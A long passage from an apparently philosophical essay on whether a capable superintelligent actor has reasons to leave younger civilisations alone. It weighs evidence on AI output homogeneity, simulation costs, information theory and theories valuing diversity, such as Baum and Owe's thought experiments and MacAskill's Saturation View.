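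Today's language models provide some evidence of how varied machine-made ideas are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They measured similarity with software that represents a text's rough meaning as a list of numbers. Two texts with the same meaning score close to 1, while randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 of the models wrote metaphors about time, most answers were versions of "time is a river". Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a page about wealth and self-help.

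In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) later found this evidence weaker than it looks. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score high on similarity even if their ideas differ. When the team collected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of them still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remained after this correction. In a fresh test with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river, while others used sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and candles. Changing the wording of the request reliably made the answers more diverse. Human writers have also long compared time to a river, but neither team collected answers from people, so nobody knows whether a crowd of them would have been more varied.

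These results are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. Developers train current models on much the same text and then reward them for answers that people like, which probably favours obvious answers. The models in these studies also generated each reply separately, without access to the other 49 and with no attempt to make it different. An actor that wanted variety could compare everything it had made and keep looking for whatever was missing. But the studies do illustrate a danger for such an actor, because many outputs, even from separately built machines, may contain only a few independent ideas. A million designed cultures could be no more independent of one another than civilisations that have been in contact for centuries.

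### Artificial evolution

The actor could rely less on its own imagination by letting its creations evolve. *The Future of Scientific Simulations* (2008) describes an early example, Thomas Ray's *Tierra* of 1991, in which small programs compete for a computer's processing time much as organisms compete for energy. Ray started it with a single program of 80 instructions that copied itself, with occasional errors. Two kinds of program that he had not written soon evolved. First came parasites, shorter programs that had lost the instructions for copying and used their neighbours' instead, and then hosts that could resist them.

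A simple artificial world can surprise the person who made it. Researchers have found it much harder to make one that keeps surprising them, and artificial worlds have tended, after a while, to produce only variations on what they already contain. Life on Earth, by contrast, has kept producing new forms for almost four billion years.

Researchers working on open-ended search try to close this gap, partly by rewarding novelty itself. In 2011 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze full of dead ends. Only 3 of 40 runs found the exit when they rewarded robots for getting close to it, compared with 39 of 40 when they rewarded robots just for ending up somewhere no earlier robot had been. In 2019 Stanley, Lehman, Rui Wang and Jeff Clune published a system called POET, which kept generating new obstacle courses for two-legged walkers while the walkers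 evolved to cross them. Some of the courses were too hard for walkers trained on them directly, and only walkers that had first adapted to other courses could finish them.

POET's courses consisted of gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground because its designers provided only those. However long it ran, it would never have produced a swimmer, because there was no water. A superintelligence could build a much richer world, and perhaps one that never runs out of new forms. Nobody yet knows how rich a world has to be for that. If it must be about as rich as a real planet, the resources it would require become important.

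### What simulated civilisations would cost

The best-known estimate comes from Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* Bostrom assumed that about 100 billion people have lived for an average of 50 years each, and that a human brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. He concluded that a computer could reproduce all human thought so far in roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations. (His figures actually multiply to about ten times as much, but this doesn't affect the argument.) He estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10^42 operations a second, enough to reproduce all that thought a million times in one second.

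These figures cover only human brains, leaving out other animals, weather and soil. Bostrom argued that a simulator could avoid most of the computation needed for the surroundings by filling in only what somebody was looking at. The inside of the Earth could stay blank, and the fine structure of a leaf could appear when a simulated botanist used a microscope. The estimate also assumes that the design of the human brain is already known. A simulator that has this design can make more humans with very few resources, but one looking for unfamiliar minds has to get their designs from somewhere.

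Estimates for re-running evolution are much higher. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated the computing power needed to repeat the evolution of nervous systems. They assumed that about 10^25 neurons are alive at any time in all animals, including insects, and that a computer had to simulate a billion years of their activity within one year. The computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron requires.

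Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate as part of a forecast of AI progress and arrived at about 10^41 operations. According to the French AI safety centre CeSIA, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestral animals were alive at any moment, with the computing power of a nematode worm on average. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft review of such figures by Ahuja and Schmidt, also lists an estimate of 10^60 operations for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule.

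| What the computer reproduces | Operations | Time at 10^42 operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| All human thought so far (Bostrom's 2003 estimate) | 10^33 to 10^36 | A millionth of a second at most |
| The brain activity of evolving animals (Cotra) | 10^41 | A tenth of a second |
| A billion years of nervous systems (Shulman and Bostrom) | About 10^38 to 10^51 | Less than a second to about a century |
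| The whole Earth, molecule by molecule (listed by Ahuja and Schmidt) | 10^60 | About 30 billion years |

An actor with such a computer could run every row except the last. The lower estimates again cover only the animals' nervous systems, and Shulman and Bostrom note that evolution took place in a physically realistic world that nobody had to simulate. They think a programmer could do without such a world, and could reduce the computation by perhaps 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude by avoiding evolution's inefficiencies. One of their examples is the endless contest between parasites and immune systems, which is certainly wasteful if the goal is intelligence. But for an actor that wants variety, a planet's parasites may be among the most interesting things on it, and a simulation without them would need less computation partly because it contained less.

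Evolving intelligence may also take extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom describe a scenario in which only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. Every civilisation would still find that its own planet had succeeded, because the other planets would have nobody to notice the failure. If something like this were true, no computer could produce a new civilisation by blind evolution, and any that the actor found among the stars would be extremely valuable as an independent case. The actor could instead start from minds it already knew, such as its own, but the results would be variations on those minds.

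Some physicists doubt that large simulations are possible. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* describes a 2025 paper by the astrophysicist Franco Vazza as showing that a universe like ours could not simulate a similar universe, but argues that this leaves the basic premise of Bostrom's argument untouched. People who wonder whether they live in a simulation can suppose that the simulators' universe has different physics. A capable actor in our own universe is bound by our physics, but it would not need to simulate a whole universe. The limits on doing so do not rule out a smaller simulation of a few billion minds and a roughly sketched planet.

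### The maker's blind spots

A simulation contains only what its maker put in and whatever follows from that. Running it for longer won't produce something the maker never thought of if nothing in the simulation can give rise to it. The lack of water in POET is an obvious example. Omissions in a superintelligence's simulation would be harder to notice, especially for the superintelligence itself.

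A superintelligence could limit the effect of its blind spots by specifying less of the simulation itself. If it simulates atoms, it does not need a theory of religion or music. If the physics is right, creatures may evolve and invent religions that the superintelligence never thought of, just as Ray's parasites appeared without his help. Any blind spots would then have to be in the physics, where a superintelligence is presumably least likely to have them.

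Simulating atoms, however, takes 10^60 operations. Every shortcut that reduces this number replaces some part of the world with the maker's beliefs about how that part behaves. A simulated botanist who looks at a leaf through a microscope can then discover nothing about leaves that the maker does not already know or assume. The fewer operations the simulation uses, the more its inhabitants' experience depends on its maker. A civilisation simulated with a feasible amount of computation may therefore produce original music and politics but be unable to surprise its maker in biology.

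How much a simulation's shortcuts matter depends on how much the actor still has to learn about the natural world. If its science is complete, the shortcuts may be so accurate that they hardly matter. But the actor would have trouble confirming this with simulations alone, because simulations built on a mistaken theory will generally agree with that theory. Comparing them with a few real planets would be a useful check.

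### Information about what really happened

A theorem from information theory, the *data-processing inequality*, limits what any simulation can reveal about real events. Let *X* be the facts about a real planet that the actor would like to know, *Y* everything it has observed that bears on them, and *Z* the output of its simulations. The simulations use only *Y* and perhaps some random numbers that have nothing to do with the planet. Write *I*(*X*; *Y*) for the amount of information that *Y* carries about *X*. The inequality is then

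*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

The proof is short. One can split the information that *Y* and *Z* together carry about *X* in two ways:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) + *I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*)

The vertical bar means "given". The second term on the left is the information that *Z* adds for someone who already has *Y*. It is zero, because *Z* comes entirely from *Y* and irrelevant noise. The last term on the right is never negative, so *I*(*X*; *Z*) cannot be larger than *I*(*X*; *Y*).

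Suppose the people of some planet use one of 1,024 equally likely writing systems, and the actor's observations narrow these down to 16. It has gained 6 of the 10 bits it needs. If it then simulates the planet a trillion times, it will still have 16 candidates, and it can get the last 4 bits only by observing the planet further.

Simulation can still be useful despite the theorem, because people can have information without being able to use it, which Bennett calls "the irony of inscrutability". An actor's observations might already imply that a certain planet will suffer an ice age, and a simulation could reveal this. Similarly, mathematical theorems all follow from the axioms, but people still have to find them.

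The more important limitation is that many uses of a civilisation don't depend on real events. Velcro would hold just as well if the walker, the dog and the burdock had all been simulated, and a proof is valid wherever it was first written down. An actor that collects inventions or music can therefore ignore the data-processing inequality. The theorem matters to an actor that wants to know what the universe contains, because it can't learn this from anything it makes itself. Such an actor might be curious, or it might want to predict how real neighbours will behave or test its theory of how life begins.

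The substitution objection still applies here, because the actor could scan the planet once, in great detail, and then do what it liked with the original. Bennett (1994) remarked that a single bacterium seems only slightly less complex than a whole bottle of its descendants. Similarly, one good record of a civilisation's libraries, genomes and brains might hold nearly everything that can be learned from the civilisation as it now is. The actor could even restart the civilisation from the record. In that case, its interest in information gives it a reason to leave the planet alone only until the scan is finished, which helps the inhabitants very little.

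A scan would miss much of a planet's past, because that information has already left the planet. By Bennett's estimate, rock can preserve at most about 10^22 bits per square metre a year, while 10^30 escape as heat. Most of what escapes is noise, but it also includes details such as where each raindrop fell in an unrecorded storm. People cannot catch up with light that has left the Earth, but an actor that already has telescopes further out may be able to capture it. In any case, observation over thousands of years would have recorded more than a single late scan could.

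The scan also leaves out the planet's future. The actor can simulate futures from the record, but chance events at the scale of atoms can grow into large differences, so a simulated future will probably not match the one the real planet would have had. It is hard to say how much is lost. If the actor dismantles the planet after scanning it, there is no real future left to learn about, and the simulated futures are just as good for most purposes. To regret losing the real one, the actor would have to care that the civilisation continues for reasons other than the information it provides.

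### Processes without a shortcut

Some processes may be impossible to predict without going through every step, a property the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram named *computational irreducibility*. An eclipse is reducible, because an astronomer can calculate its date without following the Moon through every orbit in between. If the history of a civilisation is irreducible, even a superintelligence cannot deduce what the civilisation will come up with, and has to let it happen.

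A superintelligence could simulate a civilisation's history instead of letting it happen on the planet. According to *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011), simulating a non-trivial process takes roughly as many steps as the process itself, but a faster computer can take each step more quickly. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while ordinary computer chips already switch billions of times a second. Even if a history of ten thousand years had no shortcut, simulating it might take less than a day. The paper also points out that it is often unclear whether no shortcut exists or whether nobody has found one yet, which makes it hard to be confident about what a superintelligence cannot do.

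*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) shows how close irreducibility is to Bennett's slow growth law by describing a deep string as the product of a long computation. Both imply that someone or something must carry out the computation. This gives existing civilisations one real advantage, because a planet does this by itself, in full molecular detail, and an observer only has to watch. The actor would need 10^60 operations to match four billion years of this. The advantage is largest for an actor with energy to spare and no hurry. If it is short of energy, leaving the planet alone means giving up the sunlight that falls on it, and the actor may prefer a rougher simulation that runs a million times faster.

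### What the actor would owe to simulated people

The replies so far concern what a simulation would lack, but a good enough simulation might also contain people. Bostrom's 2003 argument assumes that a mind can run on a computer as well as on a brain, and that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would have experiences. Philosophers disagree about this. If these assumptions are false, the actor can simulate wars and famines without hurting anyone. If they are true, then by Bostrom's figures a planet-sized computer running a million human histories every second would create and end about 10^17 lives each second, most of them containing considerable misery.

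Each simulated world would also be a developing civilisation, inside a far more capable actor's computer. The actor could easily cure that civilisation's diseases, but doing so would spoil the independent history it set up the simulation to obtain. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, notes that a simulation's purpose may require the simulator not to interfere. So the actor has to decide whether to leave these people alone, the same decision it faced about the original planet.

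A superintelligence that simulates a suffering planet might have heavier obligations than a bystander who comes across one, because it chose to create the people who suffer and usually chose their conditions as well. In this it is more like a parent, which is Bostrom's example of restraint. He describes parents who hope their child will take over the family farm and could legally inject a serum that would make the child want to, but who might refuse out of respect for the child's autonomy. Those parents would still be expected to call a doctor if the child fell ill. Similarly, a simulator that let a plague run its course for the sake of variety would need a better justification than a distant observer would.

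The actor has some ways around the problem. It could simulate only worlds in which life is pleasant, but it would then miss every culture that hardship shaped. It could try to build societies whose members behave like people and feel nothing. This would remove the moral difficulty, but nobody knows whether it is possible, and the actor would have to be very sure that it had succeeded. It could also deny that there is any difficulty. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom considered whether advanced civilisations might refrain from such simulations because of the suffering involved, and replied that creating a human race is not clearly wrong. Most people think it is good that humanity exists, despite its history.

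That last answer may be right, but it does not help the actor justify replacing anyone. If simulated people's lives are worth having, so are the lives of the people on the planet the actor wants to turn into a computer. And if the actor concludes that it must not meddle with the worlds it has made, it will have to explain why a world it found deserves less protection.

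## Whether variety is good in itself

An actor with no use for a planet's ideas might still think the universe is better with that planet's inhabitants in it, simply because nobody else is like them. People often feel this way about species. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, point out that every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified a treaty whose preamble affirms the "intrinsic value of biological diversity". If variety is good in itself, a capable actor has a reason to want it even if it has nothing to learn from a younger civilisation, though it is less clear that this is a reason to leave that civilisation alone.

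### How to measure variety

Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, found that researchers in fields from ecology to energy policy all measure diversity using some combination of three components: the number of kinds, their evenness (balance) and how much they differ (disparity). Twenty species of beetle are less diverse than a smaller number of insect, reptile and mammal species, because beetles are all rather alike.

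Stirling combined the components in one formula:

*D* = Σ *d*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the shares of two kinds in the whole, *d*ᵢⱼ is how different they are, and the sum runs over every pair of kinds. Suppose twenty beetle species are equally common and any two of them differ by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their score is about 0.05. If a beetle, a lizard and a mouse species are equally common and any two of them differ by 1, their score is 0.33. If the beetles then multiply until they make up 90% of the animals, with the lizards and mice at 5% each, the score falls to 0.09.

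An actor that values variety still has to decide which differences count. An engineer can treat renewable energy as one source of electricity or split it into half a dozen. Civilisations might seem very similar to an actor that compared their physics, but very different to one that compared their humour and funeral customs.

### The capsule, the box and the genie

Variety is so often useful that people have trouble telling whether they also value it for itself. Baum and Owe devised three thought experiments to separate these two reasons for valuing variety. They treat diversity as intrinsic to a group, as height is intrinsic to a person. For example, a frog and a human together have diversity that a frog alone does not.

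G. E. Moore tested for intrinsic value by imagining that a thing existed entirely alone. In Baum and Owe's version, everything in the universe is about to turn to dust and vanish, except for one space capsule that humanity can fill beforehand. It can hold either three cups, or one cup, one ball and one shoe. Nobody will ever see or use the objects, but Baum and Owe would still send the cup, the ball and the shoe.

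This preference might only reflect an attachment to human things, since these would be the last remains of civilisation. Baum and Owe therefore replace them with a "blargh", a "criftula" and a "dombit", which have never existed before and can exist only inside the capsule. Nobody knows anything about them except that they differ. Baum and Owe again prefer one of each, even if a random process, rather than humans, determines the capsule's contents. They confidently conclude that diversity is intrinsically valuable in at least some cases. They would also prefer a more diverse set of animals or people, provided that everyone's life in the capsule would be equally good whatever the mix.

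The unknown objects have no tie to humanity, but someone who has to pick three things blindly will sensibly take one of each, to avoid ending up with three of the worst. Choosing among cups and shoes avoids that risk but brings back the tie to humanity. The two cases together are better evidence than either alone, because neither the risk nor the tie to humanity explains both.

The capsule holds only three things, and a little variety might be good even if a great deal is not. The *maximisation box* makes its contents as diverse as possible without changing anything else about them, and it can expand to hold the Amazon rainforest or the Milky Way. Baum and Owe feel some pull towards a happy medium, as in a painting that is neither plain nor messy, but they tentatively conclude that more diversity is better. They suspect that the happy medium is partly a matter of taste, and it may also be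 a habit learned from real ecosystems and societies, which stop working well if they become too diverse. Human minds may also be unable to take in anything so complicated, and Baum and Owe can imagine being surer that more is better if they had more capable minds. If they are right about this, a capable actor might want far more variety than people do.

The box's effect depends on how diversity is defined. If all of humanity went in, each person might come out speaking one language shared by everyone and another spoken by nobody else. Stirling's formula favours such evenness, but Baum and Owe find it too regular. Given a hundred objects, they would prefer 80 to 90 kinds, some with more members than others, to a hundred kinds with one member each.

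The last thought experiment is about how diversity compares with other values. A *cosmic genie* will rearrange all the matter in the universe in whatever way its owner thinks morally best, an idea that Baum and Owe take from debates about very powerful AI. If well-being is what matters, the best arrangement might be a single blissful pattern repeated everywhere. Baum and Owe disagree about what to ask for. One would use diversity only to choose between arrangements that are equally good in every other way, while the other would give up a little well-being for more diversity.

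In Stirling's framework, the value of a whole is the value of its parts plus a weight δ times its diversity. Suppose the tiled universe contains 100 units of well-being and has a diversity of 0, and a more varied universe contains 99 units and has a diversity of 0.4. Someone who gives diversity a weight will prefer the varied universe if δ is more than 2.5, but someone who uses diversity only as a tiebreaker will choose the tiled universe, even if the varied one contained 99.999 units.

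Which author is right matters a great deal to a developing civilisation. Two possible futures for a planet will almost never contain exactly the same well-being, so using variety only as a tiebreaker would almost never protect anyone. An actor that did so would replace a civilisation whenever the replacement was slightly happier. Giving variety even a small weight could protect much more. For an actor with a galaxy at its disposal, the well-being gained by replacing one planet's inhabitants is a tiny part of the total, and the inhabitants' contribution to variety might be worth more.

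### Whether the intuition is about variety

In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2026) asks readers to imagine a planet on the far side of the galaxy that humans will never see or affect. He asks whether they would hope that it is bare rock or has life, and whether they would want only microbes there or something like reefs, bats and squid. He then asks whether it would be better with beings who make art and wonder about the stars, and if so, whether those beings should all share the same values or disagree. He expects most readers to choose the richer planet each time. He tells those who prefer the rock that he has "no argument against you", and admits that he has stated his view vividly without arguing for it.

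Most of these choices change more than variety. Presumably bats can feel something and microbes can't, and a planet with artists has art as well as an extra kind of inhabitant. Only the last choice keeps the population roughly the same, and even there people may have practical reasons to want disagreement. Stephen Downes, who writes about education, reaches Schwitzgebel's conclusion more pragmatically, arguing that a world where everyone valued the same things would never change. That makes diversity useful rather than good in itself.

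A sceptic can say the same about the other thought experiments. People who picture a uniform world tend to imagine being bored in it. But if its inhabitants are as happy as those of a varied world, the comparison already accounts for any boredom, and someone who still objects to the uniform world may not have accepted that its inhabitants are as happy. Baum and Owe use this kind of argument themselves when they dismiss the happy medium as a habit learned from real ecosystems, and it works equally well against their preference for more. Their best reply is the capsule, because nobody will ever see the blargh inside it and so nobody can get bored with it.

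The preference might also be aesthetic. The philosopher George Sher dismissed the intrinsic value of social diversity as a matter of taste. Baum and Owe answer that every claim about intrinsic value rests on intuition, so this is no special problem for diversity. Schwitzgebel answers that beauty needs at least an imagined spectator, whereas the distant planet's variety would be good whether or not anyone appreciated it. This is only partly convincing, because his readers imagine and appreciate the planet as they read, and he describes it very attractively.

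Other critics point to groups in which diversity seems worthless. Patrick Shin thinks it absurd to care about the racial diversity of a gang of bank robbers, and Mathieu Bouville observes that one way to make prisons more diverse would be to lock up more women. Baum and Owe reply that something can be good without being good enough to justify an action. They would prefer a racially diverse gang if the only survivors in the universe had to be violent bank robbers.

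The philosopher Walter Veit rejects Schwitzgebel's method altogether. In his view, people too easily declare that the things they happen to value have intrinsic value. If nearly everyone hopes for a varied planet, that is a fact about human psychology, and it does not show that variety would be good if nobody valued it. Veit appeals to David Hume's remark that the mind tends to spread itself on external objects, so that people mistake their own feelings for features of the world. The objection applies to happiness as much as to variety, so a defender of variety can reply that variety is no worse off than any other value.

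That reply helps less here than in most debates, because the actor that needs a reason may not be human. People may enjoy variety because noticing new foods and new places was useful to their ancestors. A machine, or a species with a different past, might have no such feeling. It would be overlooking something valuable if Schwitzgebel is right, whereas on Veit's view it would be making no mistake, and only actors that happened to like variety would have a reason to protect it.

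### Variety of experience

In *Valuing Diversity*, Livermore (2024) defends a narrower view called *heteric welfarism*, from the Greek word for "different". On this view, worlds are better if they contain more well-being, distribute it more fairly and, other things being equal, contain more varied experiences. Capsules full of unseen objects have no value. The Saturation View, on which similar lives add less and less value, is based on a similar idea.

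Livermore supports the view with a story about space colonies. A society sends out ships full of frozen embryos, and each ship will found a colony of about a million people orbiting a distant star. The society can give every ship the same million embryos, split into identical twins, or give each ship a unique population. Identical ships are easier to produce, so they would create many more colonies and more total well-being, but the colonies would stay very much alike. Livermore stipulates that the larger number of colonies more than makes up for the risk of relying on one population, and that the colonists don't mind having near copies elsewhere. Anyone who still thinks the unique colonies are better in some way has a reason to value variety separately from well-being.

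Livermore suggests measuring this variety with an index by the economist Martin Weitzman. The index starts with one life, then repeatedly adds the remaining life most similar to those already counted and records its distance from them. Diversity is the sum of these distances, so an exact copy adds nothing and a very unusual life adds a lot.

The view has some uncomfortable results. It can imply that one world is better than another even though one person is worse off in it and nobody is better off, if lives there are sufficiently more varied. It also gives a reason to use a scarce medicine to save the members of a small group with a rare culture rather than an equal number of people from a large, homogeneous group. Livermore accepts that equal respect for persons may outweigh this reason. A capable actor that could rescue only one of two planets would face the same problem.

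Suffering is an even harder case, because if every unusual experience made the world better, someone's rare and terrible illness could be preferable to an ordinary good life. Baum and Owe consider a capsule that must contain three people in excruciating pain. After struggling with the question, they tentatively conclude that it would be better for all three to have the same kind of pain. Livermore rejects this idea because it could imply that many people suffering alike is better than fewer people suffering differently. In the version he finds most plausible, only the variety of good experiences counts, and suffering is equally bad whether it is common or rare.

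This seems right, and it limits what variety can justify. A planet's unique plague would add nothing of value, so curing it would lose nothing unless the cure also made the planet's good experiences less varied. Even then, the loss might be worth accepting. Mosquera (2015), in *The Harm They Inflict When Values Conflict*, argues that diversity is valuable but that the actual harm of protecting it can outweigh the future benefits.

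### From variety to restraint

In all these accounts, the value lies in a pattern that is the same whoever made it, so the substitution objection still applies. Schwitzgebel's distant planet would have just as many kinds of creature and opinion if a capable actor had populated it last year. Livermore says that heteric welfarism does not necessarily favour what would have arisen without human interference, and that it could support creating new kinds of experience, including artificial ones.

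How much protection remains depends on how diversity is measured. Suppose an actor's own civilisation occupies 9 planets and a very different civilisation occupies one. Stirling's formula gives this a diversity of 0.09. If the actor expands to 999 planets and leaves the other civilisation its one, the score falls to about 0.001, because balance has almost disappeared. That fall would be a reason to leave room for younger civilisations to spread, or else to make more copies of them. Weitzman's index doesn't change, because the extra planets are copies, so an actor using it could occupy the rest of the galaxy as long as it kept one example of everything.

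Heteric welfarism also leaves it unclear why different civilisations should live apart. Livermore thinks individual lives are the most natural things to compare. If so, one enormous civilisation could be as diverse as a thousand separate ones, provided its members led equally different lives. The actor would have a reason to keep civilisations separate only if mixing them would make people's lives more alike.

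The maximisation box raises a more serious problem. If a planet's people had all come to speak one language and follow one religion without any outside influence, an actor that valued variety would have a reason to found new cults there or scatter the population across isolated islands. Baum and Owe stipulate that their box changes nothing but diversity, whereas a real actor would disrupt the lives of people who never asked for it. That disruption may well be a decisive objection to intervening, but the objection comes from concern for those people and would be just as strong if variety had no value.

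In *Protecting and Expanding the Richness and Diversity of Life*, Randolph and McKay (2011) propose that space explorers should protect and expand the diversity of life, a goal that can support both restraint and intervention. Explorers who found an ecosystem in a Martian cave would first have to study it without contact. They would do this to learn what the organisms need, and Randolph and McKay also want humans to help alien life flourish so that it adds to the diversity of the universe. Much of the restraint in their proposal comes from caution about the unknown and from a "cosmic Golden Rule" that humans should treat weaker life as they would want stronger visitors to treat them.

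Variety gives a reason against interventions that make everyone more alike. Livermore describes a programme that would feed wild predators a vegetarian diet, entertain them with toy prey and give contraceptives to the animals they used to hunt. The programme might greatly reduce suffering, but it could also leave wild animals with lives as uniform as those of domestic ones. An actor that governed a planet might make lives there more uniform in the same way. However, this objection would not apply to an actor that took care to keep lives varied.

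To reach restraint, the argument needs a further premise about where variety comes from:

1. Variety among civilisations is good for its own sake.
2. Variety that arises through independent development is better than an equal amount that a capable actor has made or arranged.
3. Intervention makes a civilisation's differences partly the work of the actor.

Together these premises give the actor some reason to hold back, and the argument depends mostly on premise 2. That premise also makes the value of variety depend partly on history, so the value is final but not intrinsic.

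One way to avoid premise 2 is to count origin as another difference between civilisations. If the actor had made or altered every civilisation, the universe would be less varied because none would have developed on its own. But leaving a few planets untouched would be enough to prevent this. A universe in which some civilisations developed alone and others were taught would also be more varied in this respect than one in which all were left alone. A second way to avoid the premise is to argue that the actor's blind spots would make its creations too similar, but this is a reason for restraint only until the actor learns to make them more varied.

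Philosophers have hardly examined whether manufactured variety is worth less than natural variety. *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022), a survey of theories about the value of nonhuman things, found virtually no earlier work on the intrinsic value of diversity among artefacts. The closest was *Do We Have A Moral Obligation to Synthesize Organisms to Increase Biodiversity?* (Boldt, 2013), which compares valuing species out of admiration with valuing them out of kinship. Synthetic species have no intrinsic value on the first view, but both synthetic and natural species have value on the second. Boldt finds no general duty to create species on either view. Only admiration fits premise 2. Kinship may even count against restraint, since Boldt thinks it favours changing organisms through contact with them over building new ones.

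The loss of variety also seems too small to explain why people mind extinction. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out in 1986 that, in a world with millions of species, losing a few hardly reduces diversity, yet many environmentalists care a great deal about each one. Neil Levy makes the same point about cultures by imagining a machine that painlessly assimilates a minority. In a galaxy full of civilisations, the end of any one would likewise make little difference to variety. If its end would still be a serious loss, the reason must concern that particular civilisation.

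## A theory on which similar lives add less and less value

How much the universe loses when a civilisation ends may depend on how closely the surviving civilisations resemble it. The philosopher William MacAskill, working with Christian Tarsney, has tried to make this idea precise in *The Saturation View*, a draft that the research organisation Forethought published in April 2026. It presents a theory in population ethics, which compares worlds that contain different numbers and kinds of people. Like Livermore's heteric welfarism, the theory values experiences and lives, and gives no weight to unseen objects in a capsule. Livermore treats diversity as a separate consideration from well-being, whereas MacAskill uses a single formula to account for both.

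### The monoculture problem

Suppose a future civilisation can create digital minds and copy them perfectly. It could search for the kind of life that yields the most well-being for the energy used, and fill every computer it has with copies of that life. On most formal theories of population ethics, this would be the best use of its resources. MacAskill calls this the *monoculture problem*.

He compares two worlds. In *Variety*, a vast number of people lead excellent lives that differ in personality, interests and achievements, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. *Homogeneity* has the same number of people, but all of them are exact copies of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but two widely accepted principles together imply the opposite:

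- *Pareto*: if two worlds contain the same people, and in the first nobody is worse off and somebody is better off, the first world is better.
- *Anonymity*: if two worlds have the same number of people at each level of well-being, they are equally good.

Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that Variety has three people, with well-being of 98, 99 and 100.

1. Raise the first two people to 100 and leave their lives otherwise as different as before. By Pareto, this improved world is better than Variety.
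2. Homogeneity has three copies of the third person, all at 100. The improved world also has three people at 100, so by Anonymity the two are equally good.
3. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

MacAskill solves this by restricting both principles to comparisons in which the types of life or experience stay the same. Step 1 then still works, but step 2 fails, because three copies are not the same types as three different people. The restriction must also apply to Pareto, because a change could make everyone better off but also much more alike.

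### Types, intensity and saturation

The theory starts with a map of all possible types of experience. An experience's *type* is its qualitative character, such as how joyful or awestruck it feels, how complex it is and what it represents. Its level of well-being is not part of its type. A measure of distance places similar types near each other, so two kinds of contentment might be close together and far from creative insight.

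Each good experience adds *intensity* to its own point on the map, in proportion to its well-being, and usually a smaller amount to nearby points. A *saturation function*, φ, turns the total intensity at each point into value. The function is concave, so each extra unit of intensity adds less value than the one before, and it is bounded, so it approaches 1 but never passes it. MacAskill compares this to lighting a colour wheel with tiny lamps. The first lamps over the red part brighten it a lot, but later ones make hardly any difference.

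The appendix to the draft gives the intensity of good experiences at a point *s* as

*I*⁺(*s*) = Σ *u*ᵢ σ(*t*ᵢ, *s*)

where *u*ᵢ is the well-being of each good experience and *t*ᵢ is its type. The weight σ is 1 at the experience's own type and falls to 0 beyond a certain distance. Bad experiences have their own intensity, *I*⁻(*s*), which works the same way. The value of a world is then

*V* = ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁺(*s*)) dμ(*s*) − ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁻(*s*)) dμ(*s*)

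The integrals add up value over the whole map, μ measures the size of each area, and *C*(*s*) sets how much value is available at each point. MacAskill assumes that the total available value is finite, which limits how good any world can be. Because every experience has a limited reach, copies of a single type can never get close to that limit.

A toy version in the draft has nine types, arranged in a three-by-three grid. An experience spreads its intensity equally over its own square and every square that touches it, including diagonally. An intensity of *x* on a square counts for φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1). The example world contains two experiences of a red type, with well-being of 3 and 5, one purple experience of 6, and one turquoise experience of −4. Red is in a corner, so its 8 units spread over four squares, 2 to each. Purple is next to it in the middle of an edge, so its 6 units spread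 over six squares, 1 to each. Four squares receive both and have an intensity of 3, worth 0.75 each. The other two have an intensity of 1, worth 0.5 each, so the good experiences contribute 4 in total. Turquoise, in another corner, spreads 4 units of suffering over four squares and subtracts 0.5 for each, so the world is worth 2.

A monoculture on this grid is worth less than 6, however many copies it contains, because one type reaches at most six squares. A varied world can approach 9. Barely good experiences belong in the central square and reach only that square, so a world with nothing else in it is worth less than 1.

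This last feature matters if an actor is considering replacing a flourishing planet with an enormous number of minds whose lives are barely worth living. If only total well-being counts, a large enough number of such minds would always make the replacement an improvement. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the *Repugnant Conclusion*. MacAskill's theory avoids it by assuming that barely good experiences can cover only a small part of the map. He offers some independent support for this assumption, such as that creative insight is never barely good, but he also says he can justify it by its results. However, great joys and great sufferings can nearly cancel out within one life, and on his preferred version of the theory, a large enough population of such lives could still be better than the flourishing planet, a conclusion he does not find repugnant.

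### When the theory favours restraint

A simpler calculation, not taken from the draft, illustrates what the theory implies for a capable actor. Suppose the map consists of regions too far apart to affect one another, and that *x* units of well-being in a region are worth 1 − e^(−*x*).

| Change to the world | Value added |
|---|---|
| Ten units in one empty region | about 1.00 |
| Five units in each of two empty regions | about 1.99 |
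| One unit in an empty region | about 0.63 |
| One unit in a region that already has ten | about 0.00003 |

The same unit of happiness is worth about 22,000 times as much in the empty region as in the crowded one.

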